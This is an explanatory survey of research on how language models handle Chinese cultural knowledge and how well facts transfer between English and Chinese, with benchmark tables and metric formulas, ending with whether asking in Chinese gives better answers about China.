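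About 83% of the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions contain a trap. A wrong option may be based on the assumption that a symbol means the same thing everywhere, or that a foreign custom is the local equivalent of a familiar one. Both types of question have fixed answers, while experts judge the short-answer replies on whether they fit the context, are sensitive to the culture and make sense.

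The models are old, but the experiment is still useful because it tried to separate missing knowledge from failure to use it. The models received the scene alone, then with a one-sentence definition of the concept, and then with a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ. The scores below are for the Chinese items, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Scene alone | With a definition | With a detailed explanation |
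|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge, and that their main problem is applying it in the scene. GPT-4o's result supports this conclusion, because a one-sentence definition more than doubled its score despite giving little information about how to behave at a wedding. DeepSeek-R1's result is harder to interpret. Its score rose little with the definition and a great deal with the detailed explanation, which may have contained the answer.

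It is also unclear what the lowest scores measure. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.11, but if each multiple-choice question has four options, blind guessing would earn about 0.26 even with no credit for the short answers. Either the traps drew the model to wrong answers, or it had trouble with the answer format, as SEA-LION may have had on *RegioZH*.

*CCU-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different diagnosis. It has 3,029 questions in five formats about symbols in China, Japan and Mexico, covering the image itself, what it suggests and the emotion it carries. A model first has to understand a symbol within one culture, then match it with one from another culture and recognise where the two might clash. For example, it might have to recognise that white chrysanthemums at a Chinese funeral have something in common with marigolds on the Mexican Day of the Dead, but that the two occasions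 differ greatly in mood.

The 19 models averaged 57.8%, but that figure combines three countries, so it doesn't measure performance on Chinese culture alone. Closed models did better than open ones. Matching symbols between cultures was the hardest part. The models mostly followed the instructions without trouble, and their main errors were gaps in cultural knowledge, misread intentions and poor reasoning about conflicts.

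The failures in these tests probably have more than one cause. GPT-5.1's trouble with pinyin abbreviations seems to come from missing knowledge, because it does well on English abbreviations. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the right facts about "river crab" and still gave the wrong phrase. A Chinese-English dictionary in the prompt would help with the pinyin abbreviations but not with the "river crab" error.

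### English holidays in a Chinese answer

Requests often don't specify a culture, so the model has to assume one. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence of what models assume. When asked in Chinese for ten public holidays, ChatGPT included Thanksgiving, Halloween, St. Patrick's Day and Independence Day but left out the Mid-Autumn Festival and the Dragon Boat Festival.

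They made the same request for songs, books, films, celebrities, heroes, historical events and mountains, and counted how many of each ten items belonged to the culture of the language. For Chinese, ChatGPT averaged 1.0 out of 10 and GPT-4 averaged 1.8. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, did better, averaging 7.0. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu trained on comparable amounts of Chinese and English, averaged 7.6.

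ChatGPT fell short even though it could produce the right information. When the prompt began "In the culture of Chinese", it listed the Lantern Festival, Tomb Sweeping Day, the Dragon Boat Festival and the Winter Solstice. Across the non-English languages, naming the culture raised the average from 1.4 to 9.9. A vaguer instruction to consider the culture of the query's language didn't help, and ChatGPT replied that it had no culture of its own.

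The score is based on the assumption that a person who writes in Chinese wants Chinese items. The prompt was for ten public holidays and named no country, so holidays from a mix of countries would have been a fair answer, but a list of mostly American and Irish holidays is harder to justify.

These results are old, and newer models may respond differently to Chinese prompts. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that questions in Chinese reliably led chatbots to assume China's institutions. This is the opposite of what happened with the holiday list, though it isn't a direct retest because the paper covered laws and public offices, not holidays.

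### Whose norms does a model assume?

*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) compared social norms written by people and by GPT-4o. Both read the plots of 20 films each from China, India, Iran and the United States and wrote down the rules of behaviour they found, such as "It is immoral to carry on an affair while married". People from each country then rated the rules and found GPT-4o's about as accurate as the human ones, except for China, where the human rules scored 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. The model's rules were also more generic.

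To find GPT-4o's default, the researchers had it rate rules from 1 to 5 with no culture named, and then rate them again "as someone with" a Chinese, Indian, Iranian or American background. They collected 30 ratings for each rule under each condition, and compared the two sets using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(r) log[P(r)/M(r)] + ½ Σ Q(r) log[Q(r)/M(r)]

Here P(r) is the share of default answers that gave rating r, Q(r) is the share for the named culture, and M(r) is the average of the two. D is zero if the two sets of ratings are the same and grows as they overlap less. The average D was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China.

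GPT-4o's default ratings were closest to those it gave as an American and furthest from those it gave as a Chinese person. However, no Chinese people took part in this comparison, and the model's impression of them could be a caricature. Chinese annotators moderately agreed with the rule "It is bad to work all of the time". GPT-4o mostly disagreed when playing a Chinese person but strongly agreed by default, so its default may have been closer to real Chinese opinion on this rule. Part of the distance of 0.33 could therefore come from stereotypes about China.

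*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, September 2026) reports a larger test, which compared models' predictions with survey answers. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 situations, such as laughing at a funeral, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average rating in each society, and also asked for ratings with no society named.

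The default still looked American when compared with the models' own predictions. For three of the four models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the model's predictions for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared the defaults with people's actual answers, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th closest out of 90.

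The models' predictions about other societies were also unreliable. The differences they predicted between societies were on average less than half as large as the real ones. They were also poor at predicting which societies would be stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation between predictions and survey results averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is perfect. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper.

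These results make GPT-4o's distance from China harder to interpret, because they show that a model's impression of a society does not represent its people well. Eriksson and colleagues didn't test whether China was still the furthest from the default, so that part of the earlier finding has not been directly retested.

### Not every default is American

Other recent studies mostly find a Western lean. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Luther and Brown gave eight models a questionnaire on cultural values. When the prompt named no culture, most models' answers were closest to the values of the United States. When it named a country, seven of the eight moved closer to that country's values, but the models had trouble matching China and Japan, even though two came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026),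 which used only English prompts, also found a single Western-leaning profile in open-weight models.

Results are more mixed on tasks other than values questionnaires. In *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026), when the prompt named no culture, the models' metaphors for time, death and freedom leaned towards the American ones, but their metaphors for family did not. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) measured how often a model changed its answer when the user added "I am from" and a country. If the answer rarely changes, the default may already suit that country. By this measure, Qwen-32B's default was closest to China and furthest from the United States. The default of Google's Gemma-31B was also furthest from the United States, but that of Google's Gemini 3.1 was furthest from China.

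When a model often changes its answer after a country is mentioned, its original default wasn't necessarily foreign to the user. The model may be overadjusting, as GPT-4o seems to have done with Chinese attitudes to work. Still, the contrast between Gemma and Gemini suggests that a developer's nationality doesn't reliably predict its model's default.

The question format also affects how much models favour Anglophone norms. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on norms from different countries. With no supporting information in the prompt, the models favoured Anglophone norms by 22 to 26 points when they wrote freely. When they chose from a list, the gap was 11 points for Qwen, 8 for Llama and about 1 in the other direction for Gemma. The models often recognised the right local behaviour among the options but didn't suggest it themselves. A multiple-choice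 test would miss much of this bias, which matters because most people ask chatbots open questions, such as how to behave at a Chinese wedding.

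## Does knowledge learned in one language reach answers in the other?

Much of what a model learns in one language reaches its answers in another, but a good deal does not. One test uses facts that only one language's Wikipedia covers. In early 2025, the top-scoring model gave the right answer in another language for 65% of the facts it got right in the original language, and a newer model reached 78% in 2026. Small models that learned invented facts in English recalled at most 27% of them in Chinese, or 31% after extra training meant to link the two languages. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think models have trouble retrieving facts they learned in another language, while others think models can retrieve them but answer less consistently.

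### From an English fact to a Chinese answer

Suppose a model's training data states only in English that Woodrow Wilson was born in Staunton, Virginia, and a user asks in Chinese where 伍德罗·威尔逊 was born. The model has to match the Chinese name to Wilson, retrieve his birthplace, and write it in Chinese as 斯汤顿, and it can fail at any of these steps.

A model processes text in stages called layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. If the numbers for 威尔逊 and "Wilson" become similar after a few layers, what the model learned about one will tend to apply to the other. Researchers call such shared representations a shared concept space. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) looks for one by moving numbers between prompts. For example, one prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another for the Chinese translation of the French word for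 "lemon". The researchers replace the numbers for "lemon" with those for "book", averaged over several languages. If the model then writes 书 ("book"), the numbers represent the idea of a book in a form the model can also use in Chinese.

The researchers repeated this test on copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Shared concepts appeared early, but how well a language connected to them depended on how much of the training text was in that language. An English-centred model may therefore connect Chinese words to these concepts less reliably than it connects English words.

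A model can also find the right answer but fail to give it in the right language. *PolyFact* (2026) tracks how highly a model ranks the correct answer at each layer, both in English and in the language of the question. In a Spanish example, "London" ranked high in the later layers, but the model didn't produce "Londres". A Chinese example showed the same pattern, though these examples don't show how often this happens. Extra training that rewarded consistent answers across languages reduced the problem.

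### When the names don't match

The "London" example fits a common theory that models trained mostly on English do much of their intermediate processing in something close to English. If so, they depend heavily on converting names into that form and back. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trouble with names correlates with trouble recalling facts.

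They used 2,619 simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, in 17 languages including Chinese. Twelve models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families, with up to 13 billion parameters, answered a question about each fact in each language. In a separate task, the models translated the names in each fact, here "France" and "Paris", between every pair of languages. Both tasks came with three worked examples. The researchers then measured how consistently each model recalled facts in each pair of languages:

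consistency = facts right in both languages ÷ facts right in at least one

Suppose a model gets 600 facts right in English, 450 in Chinese and 400 in both. It gets 650 right in at least one language, so its consistency is 400 ÷ 650, or 62%.

Models recalled facts more consistently between two languages when they were better at translating names between those languages. The correlation was above 0.7 in every model for the name in the question and above 0.5 for the name in the answer, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

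The correlation doesn't prove that names are the cause. Spanish and Catalan share many spellings, and a model trained on a lot of both will probably do well on names and facts alike. A second experiment by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence. Adding the subject's English name to prompts in other languages substantially raised both accuracy and consistency, especially in English-centred models. The English name doesn't contain the answer, so these models must already have learned many of the facts.

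### Facts that only one Wikipedia covers

Most well-known facts appear in many languages, so a correct answer in Chinese may come from Chinese text rather than transfer from another language. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *ECLEKTIC* by choosing Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt in German.

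ECLeKTic has 384 questions that models have to answer from memory, including 35 from Chinese Wikipedia and 39 from English Wikipedia. Google's Gemini wrote each question and its answer from the opening sentences of a Wikipedia article, and people checked them. The team then translated each question into the test's other 11 languages and had people check the translations.

The test has two scores. Overall success is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the source language and the language of the question. The transfer score leaves out facts that the model got wrong in the source language:

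transfer = right in both languages ÷ right in the source language

Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success rate, 41.3%, and a transfer score of 65.0%. GPT-4o came second overall but had a slightly higher transfer score, 67.0%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 had a transfer score of only 23.5%.

Facts transferred more easily between languages that share a script. They transferred well between languages written in Latin letters, including Indonesian, which isn't related to the others, and relatively well between Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters. But the scores for single pairs of languages are based on very few questions. The lowest, 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese, is what 4 right answers out of 17 would give.

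Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly helpful prompts. The table shows its scores in percentages.

| Added to the prompt | Overall success | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5 | 62.3 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3 | 64.4 |
| Name of the source language | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Name of the source language and title of the article | 47.4 | 75.8 |
| Text from the article, in the source language | 94.3 | 96.0 |

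When given the article's text, the model could read in one language and answer in another almost perfectly. Its main difficulty was therefore retrieving the fact from memory. Giving it the title also helped, perhaps because the title often contains the name of the person or thing in its original spelling.

### Newer models and a problem with the transfer score

Piratla and colleagues ran the same test on later models and reported their accuracy in the source language and in the other languages separately.

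| Model | Right in source language | Right in other languages | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 58.6% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9% | 49.0% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3% | 30.9% | 23.7% |

GPT-5's overall success rate was 51%, but its accuracy fell by only 6 points outside the source language. Most of its failures were on facts it didn't reliably get right in any language.

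The newest results are in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, June 2026). Gemini 3 Flash had a transfer score of 78.0%, compared with 66.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same formula gives 79% for GPT-5's results in the table, so Gemini 3 Flash was not clearly better than the best models of 2025.

Bajpai and colleagues also argue that the transfer score is misleading. Suppose a model has low confidence in a fact from Hindi Wikipedia and gets it right half the time in both Hindi and Chinese. When it is right in Hindi, it will also be right in Chinese only half the time, so its transfer score is 50%, even though it does equally well in both languages. If its confidence rises and it gets the fact right 90% of the time in both languages, its transfer score rises to 90%, although transfer has not changed.

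Their alternative is the Hardness Adjusted Transfer score, or HAT. They ask every question ten times in each language and fit a straight line through the results:

success rate in other languages = m × success rate in source language

The slope, m, is the HAT score. A score of 100% means a model does equally well in both languages, however much it knows. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.7% and Gemini 3 Flash 84.6%, a rise of about 3 points, compared with 12 points on the transfer score. Most of the newer model's progress seems to be in knowing the facts better in their source language. Both HAT scores are averages over many languages, so the gap for Chinese alone may be larger or smaller.

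### Teaching a fact in one language only

ECLeKTic assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of a model's training text in that language. Nobody outside the company that trained the model can check this. Lasik and colleagues avoided the assumption by inventing 400 Polish people for their test, CLKT_X. Its questions cover when each person was born and died and which of Poland's 20 largest cities they lived in.

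The researchers trained the models on English questions and answers about all of these people and on Chinese ones about half of them, which showed the models what such Chinese questions look like. Training continued until a model got 90% of a set of check questions right. The researchers then asked in Chinese about the people whose details had appeared only in English, and did the same with French and other languages. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

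| Model | French | Chinese | Years, in Chinese | Cities, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 46.8 | 26.6 | 18.4 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3B | 36.0 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 35.2 |
| Llama 1B | 36.1 | 24.9 | 17.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen 8B | 26.6 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 27.7 |

All four models did worse in Chinese than in French. Qwen did worst in both languages, so its low Chinese score may partly reflect how it learns from this kind of training.

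The models got fewer than one year in five right, even though a year such as 1867 has the same digits in English and Chinese and needs no translation. The team also chose Polish names partly because other languages often leave them unchanged, which makes the names easier to match. Mismatched names and trouble writing the answer in Chinese therefore don't explain the low scores well, so the most likely problem is retrieval. The models scored higher on cities, but one of 20 cities is far easier to guess than a year, so the higher scores don't show that knowledge of cities transfers better.

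Training on a few sentence patterns may tie a fact to its English wording more tightly than training on ordinary text would. The same Llama 8B did much better on 400 real people, answering 52.3% of questions correctly in English and 49.5% in Chinese. These facts may have transferred better because they appeared in many different texts, but Llama may also have been trained on Chinese texts about these people.

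Lasik and colleagues also tried alignment training, which teaches a model to represent a sentence and its translation with similar numbers and to follow instructions across languages. It raised the share of Chinese questions that Llama 3B answered correctly from 18.3% to 31.4%, but lowered Llama 1B's from 24.9% to 19.9%. Llama 3B also improved in Polish. Models with far more than 8 billion parameters might respond differently.

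### Taking the facts out of the training text

The results for real people do not show whether Llama transferred facts from English or learned them again from Chinese text. One way to tell is to remove the facts from the training text in the second language, as *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) did for English and Persian.

Researchers started with a model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, using several versions of the text. They tested each version of the model on 500 facts about people, places and other subjects. The model had to pick the right answer from five plausible options, so guessing would score 20%.

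| Persian training text | Right in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete text | 46.6% |
| Without sentences containing both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence mentioning the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of random text | 47.2% |

Removing every mention of the subjects lowered the model's score by 14 points, while removing a similar amount of random text did not lower it. The drop must therefore come from the missing facts rather than from having less Persian training text. This is causal evidence that the model had learned many of these facts directly from Persian text.

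Some knowledge did transfer from English to Persian. The model trained on Persian text with no mentions of the subjects got 39.9% of facts right in Persian if it also got them right in English, but only 24.4% if it didn't. Compared with the untrained model, Persian training raised accuracy by 20.6 points with the complete text and by 6.4 points without the subjects. So at most about a third of the gain could have come from connecting Persian questions to English facts.

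Deleting every mention of a subject also deletes its Persian name, so the model may have failed because it didn't recognise the name. Oji and colleagues tested this by putting the names back in neutral sentences that revealed no facts about the subjects. The score fell further, to 28.0%. Seeing the name was evidently not enough, though the repetitive sentences may also have lowered the score.

Transfer also depended on how often the English text mentioned a subject. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred hardly better than chance, while those about subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions reached about 50%. Iranian and other Persian-related subjects had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for internationally known ones. If the same holds for Chinese, English text will help a model much more with Confucius than with a Qing dynasty county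 official.

The Persian result may not hold for Chinese. Like Chinese, Persian uses a different script from English, but the model had only 572 million parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment with Chinese or with a large model.

### A barrier or an unsteady answer?

Piratla and colleagues offer a rival explanation for the losses on ECLeKTic. They argue that a model asked in another language can usually reach the fact, but that its answers vary more. They distinguish this variance from bias, in which the answers centre on the wrong value.

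In an invented example, an organisation dates from 1992, and two models answer a Chinese question about its founding year ten times each:

| | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| High variance | 1987, 1989, 1990, 1992, 1992, 1992, 1992, 1993, 1995, 1998 | 1992 |
| High bias | 1974, 1975, 1975, 1975, 1975, 1975, 1975, 1975, 1975, 1976 | 1975 |

A user who asks the high-variance model once will get the wrong year 60% of the time. But its most common answer is right, so asking ten times and taking a vote gives the right year. Voting doesn't help with the high-bias model, because its most common answer, 1975, is wrong.

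The account rests on the usual formula for turning a model's scores for possible answers into probabilities:

P(answer i) = exp(α zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(α zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of answer i, the sum runs over all possible answers, and α sets how strongly the model favours answers with high scores. If the problem is variance, the scores stay the same in both languages but α is smaller in the second. Suppose a model gives 1992 a probability of 80% in Hindi and two other years 10% each. If α halves in Chinese, 1992 drops to 59% but is still the most likely answer. If 1992 starts at 99% in Hindi, it drops only to 88%. Facts with a higher probability in the first language should therefore carry over better to the second, which is what the researchers found.

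The researchers tested the theory by collecting ten answers per question in each language from Gemini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek models. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then compared the average in the source language with the average in the others. The averages moved closer together as more answers were included. For about 90% of the questions, the remaining distance was no larger than expected between correct answers worded differently.

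GPT-5's accuracy figures also fit this account. It was right only in the source language in 13.7% of cases and only in the other language in 7.7%. If the model could use facts only in their source language, the second figure should be close to zero, apart from lucky guesses and facts it had read elsewhere.

However, the 90% figure is probably too high. The researchers averaged the answers from all 11 other languages, so correct answers in French and Spanish could hide a consistent error in Chinese. Two wrong answers can also have similar meanings, such as the names of two Argentine universities. Questions about years avoid this problem, and on them repeated sampling left no significant difference in accuracy for three of four models. But there are only about 70 such questions, too few to rule out a modest gap.

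The Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded in 1992. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave founding years that averaged 1991.7 with the usual amount of randomness, but it always answered 1986 when randomness was switched off. If 1992 were the most likely of its varied answers, switching off randomness should have produced it. Piratla and colleagues suspect a side effect of the setting, but the result suggests that an average can be right even when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

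Variance also doesn't explain why answers become less steady in another language. Names are probably part of the reason. When the researchers translated a question but kept its names in the original language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the lost accuracy. An unfamiliar spelling might weaken a model's link to a fact without breaking it, which would make its answers less steady. But unfamiliar spellings don't always matter. Models answered a question about Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site, correctly in almost every language, although the name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

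No one has tested the variance account on CLKT_X, because Lasik and colleagues recorded only each model's most likely answer. Asking the models the same questions repeatedly would show whether the wrong years they give cluster around the right one.

### Reasoning through several languages

If a model can recall a fact more easily in some languages than in others, it might do better by switching languages before it answers. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen 3. The prompt tells the model to work out which language is most likely to hold the information, translate the question into that language, answer in it, and translate the answer back. The model uses no search engine and gets no extra training.

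In one case, a model was asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied. When it reasoned in English, it gave a plausible but wrong answer, the University of Buenos Aires. When it could choose the language, it reasoned in Spanish and correctly named the National University of La Plata.

The method improved all six models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ECLeKTic for questions in Chinese and English. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

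| Method | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 36.7 | 44.5 |
| Reason in the language of the question | 48.7 | 49.2 |
| Reason in English | 49.5 | 44.5 |
| Choose a language and reason in it | 55.5 | 56.2 |
| 13 attempts in the language of the question | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| 13 attempts, choosing a language each time | 62.5 | 57.8 |

Diskind and colleagues conclude that the change of language matters more than the reasoning, which is true of the average over all 12 languages but not of Chinese. Reasoning in Chinese before answering added 12 points, and choosing a language added another 7. Small differences in the table may not be meaningful, because scores on English questions differ by almost 5 points between "reason in the language of the question" and "reason in English", which are nearly the same instruction.

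If variance in the answers were the only problem, 13 attempts in Chinese should have recovered most of the lost facts. Those attempts reached 53.9%, while 13 attempts with a free choice of language reached 62.5%. That is a gain of 8.6 points on Chinese questions, compared with 3.9 on English ones. Switching languages therefore seems to recover some facts that repeated sampling in Chinese doesn't, although the method for picking the final answer also affects these scores.

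Telling a model to think in Chinese can improve its answers to English questions about China. In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, Kang and Kim (2025) found that this instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score on English versions of Chinese questions from 61.2% to 64.4%.

The multilingual method also helped with facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested. On a set of Chinese questions about these facts, accuracy was 37.3% when the model answered directly, 53.4% when it reasoned in Chinese, and 66.6% with 13 attempts in languages of its choice. A model can evidently have trouble recalling a fact in Chinese even when Chinese text about it exists.

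Thirteen attempts take many times as much computation as one, and the model still has to pick the right answer. On the Chinese ECLeKTic questions, at least one attempt was right 84.1% of the time, but the selected answer was right only 62.5% of the time. Some of that difference comes from lucky guesses, which are more likely with 13 attempts. Using several languages within a single response takes less computation but adds almost nothing, because in 99% of cases the model repeated the answer it had given in the first language.

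## Is it better to ask about Chinese matters in Chinese or in English?

Models usually answer questions about Chinese culture better in Chinese, though most do better in English on questions that need no local knowledge. In the largest comparison, a model that scored 60% in English would on average score about 71% in Chinese on questions about China and about 49% in Chinese on culture-neutral questions. Some of the advantage of using Chinese may come from the test itself, because the questions about China were originally in Chinese and were translated into English.

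### Two reasonable expectations

Most models have a better command of English than of Chinese, so one would expect them to answer better in English. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English than in the language of the question, although translating a question into English sometimes introduced errors.

One would expect better answers in Chinese, because most facts about China are written in Chinese. Suppose a user wants to know how much 压岁钱 to give a nephew. This is the money that older relatives give children at the Spring Festival. English has several names for it, including "lucky money" and "red envelope money", but far less text about how much people give. A model that learned the usual amount from Chinese web pages may fail to recall it when asked in English, just as models don't always use facts they learned in English when they answer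 in Chinese.

### Changing the language and the culture separately

*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) varies the language of a question independently of the culture it asks about. The questions came from BLEnD, which covers everyday life, such as the age at which children start preschool, and has a separate list of accepted answers for each country. The researchers asked about China and the United States in both Chinese and English, with 500 questions in each of the four combinations, and did the same for five other languages. Eight models gave short answers to the questions, which were not multiple-choice.

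The models scored an average of 8.8 percentage points higher in Chinese than in English on questions about China, and did best in English on questions about the United States. The local language's advantage over English was 15.7 points for Indonesian, but scores in Persian were about 1 point lower than in English. Ying and colleagues attribute the Persian result to models such as Bloomz-7B, which were trained on little or no Persian text.

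Three of the same models did worse in Chinese than in English on translations of two general tests, so a better command of Chinese can't explain the 8.8 points. The table gives their scores as percentages, with English first.

| Model | School mathematics | MMLU exam |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.1 / 60.2 | 64.4 / 54.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2 / 77.9 | 73.4 / 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3 / 80.3 | 71.3 / 60.8 |

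Models don't always answer questions about the local culture best when asked in the local language, though. When the questions were in Spanish, seven of the eight models still did better on those about the United States than on those about Spain.

The marking may account for some of the Chinese advantage. The English answer lists are translations, and a Chinese food or custom can have several English names. A model that answers "doujiang" in English may lose the point if the list has "soy milk", whereas in Chinese it would almost certainly write 豆浆.

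Ying and colleagues also recorded the five most active neurons in each layer of two of the models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A neuron is one of the values that a layer computes. They counted how many of these neurons were active for the Chinese version of a question but not for the English one. In both models, the share was higher for questions about China than for questions about the United States. The researchers think these neurons help the model reach knowledge that it can't fully use in English. This explanation fits the scores, but the evidence is only a correlation, and Spanish didn't follow the pattern. The researchers didn't test whether switching off just the Chinese-only neurons removed the advantage.

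Other tests that don't offer a list of options mostly agree:

- Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, had native speakers rate free-text answers about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Models consistently did better in the local language. The gap was narrower for everyday habits, perhaps because people rarely write down what everyone around them knows but do explain it to foreigners.
- Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturALL*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro practical problems in 14 languages, such as choosing suitable flowers for a festival. With web search, it solved 44.5% in the original languages and 36.4% in English translation. The language of the question may also have affected which web pages it found.
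- *MultiLoKo* (2025) asked local questions in 31 languages. On average, the local language beat English by about 6 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3 for GPT-4o, but it trailed English by 5 points for the chat version of Mixtral 8x22B.

The last two results are averages over many languages, so the figures for Chinese may differ.

### Separating ability from difficulty

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang and colleagues tried to measure a model's command of a language separately from its access to local knowledge. They tested 79 models in English and 13 other languages. For Chinese, they used 2,058 culture-neutral questions and 1,000 questions about China, all in both Chinese and English. The questions about China came from CMMLU, a Chinese exam-style test, and native speakers confirmed that the questions required local knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English, and the researchers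 dropped any translation the native speakers found unclear or wrong.

There is good reason to test models with questions from China rather than translated American ones. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared translations of MMLU with local tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The translated test ranked 29 models in nearly the same order as a Swedish test based on school and professional exams, with an agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Its agreement with a test of facts about Sweden was only 0.51.

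The culture-neutral questions and the questions about China may differ in difficulty, so comparing raw percentages can mislead. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles a model's errors, while a fall from 55% to 50% barely changes them. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an item-response model, a tool from exam research:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is a model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The model's chance of answering correctly is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is 1 higher than difficulty, and 27% when it is 1 lower.

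Each model gets four abilities for the Chinese comparison, one for each type of question in each language. Each question has one difficulty for both languages. A program adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until they predict the recorded answers as well as possible. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the prediction, so the researchers set the average difficulty to zero to fix the scale.

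They then calculated three gaps for each model:

GlobalGap = θ(neutral, Chinese) − θ(neutral, English)

LocalGap = θ(about China, Chinese) − θ(about China, English)

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap estimates how much the model gains or loses from its proficiency in Chinese. LocalGap combines that effect with any advantage Chinese has in accessing knowledge about China. Subtracting GlobalGap from LocalGap leaves the knowledge advantage.

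The average GlobalGap for Chinese was −0.44 and the average LocalGap was +0.48, so the KnowledgeGap was:

0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92

To convert these numbers to percentages, suppose a model gets 60% of questions right in English. Its odds of a right answer are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41. Switching to Chinese lowers this to −0.03 on culture-neutral questions, or about 49% right, and raises it to 0.89 on questions about China, or about 71%. If the model's Chinese were as good as its English, switching would add the full 0.92 to 0.41 on questions about China, and it would score about 79%. A stronger model's scores would change less. If it scored 90% in English, it would score about 85% in Chinese on culture-neutral questions and 94% on questions about China.

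These conversions are exact for a single question and approximate for a set of mixed difficulty.

The word "masked" in the title refers mainly to languages in which weak command hides the advantage in knowledge:

| Language | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −0.44 | +0.48 | +0.92 |
| French | −0.37 | +0.42 | +0.79 |
| Telugu and Nepali, average | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |

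By this measure, Telugu and Nepali help models reach local knowledge about as much as Chinese does, but models handle these two languages so poorly that they still score better in English. In Chinese, the gain in local knowledge outweighs the weaker command of the language, so on average a user can expect better answers about China by asking in Chinese. The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of cases across the languages and models that Zhang and colleagues present.

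### Which models gain most from Chinese?

Chinese-built models gain the most from being asked in Chinese. Their average LocalGap for Chinese was +1.07, compared with +0.28 for the other models. For a model that scores 60% in English, that would mean scoring about 81% in Chinese if it was built in China and 66% if it was built elsewhere.

Most of this difference seems to come from knowledge rather than command of the language. The KnowledgeGap was +1.44 for Chinese-built models and +0.74 for the rest. Subtracting these from the LocalGaps gives GlobalGaps of −0.37 and −0.46, so both groups did better in English on culture-neutral questions, by nearly the same amount. But the comparison included only six Chinese-built models, all from the Qwen and GLM families, so they are a narrow sample of Chinese developers.

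Four closed models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also answered most local questions better in the local language. Using that language hurt their answers to culture-neutral questions relatively little, so this loss hid less of the advantage on local questions. This suggests that asking in Chinese is still worthwhile with a strong American model.

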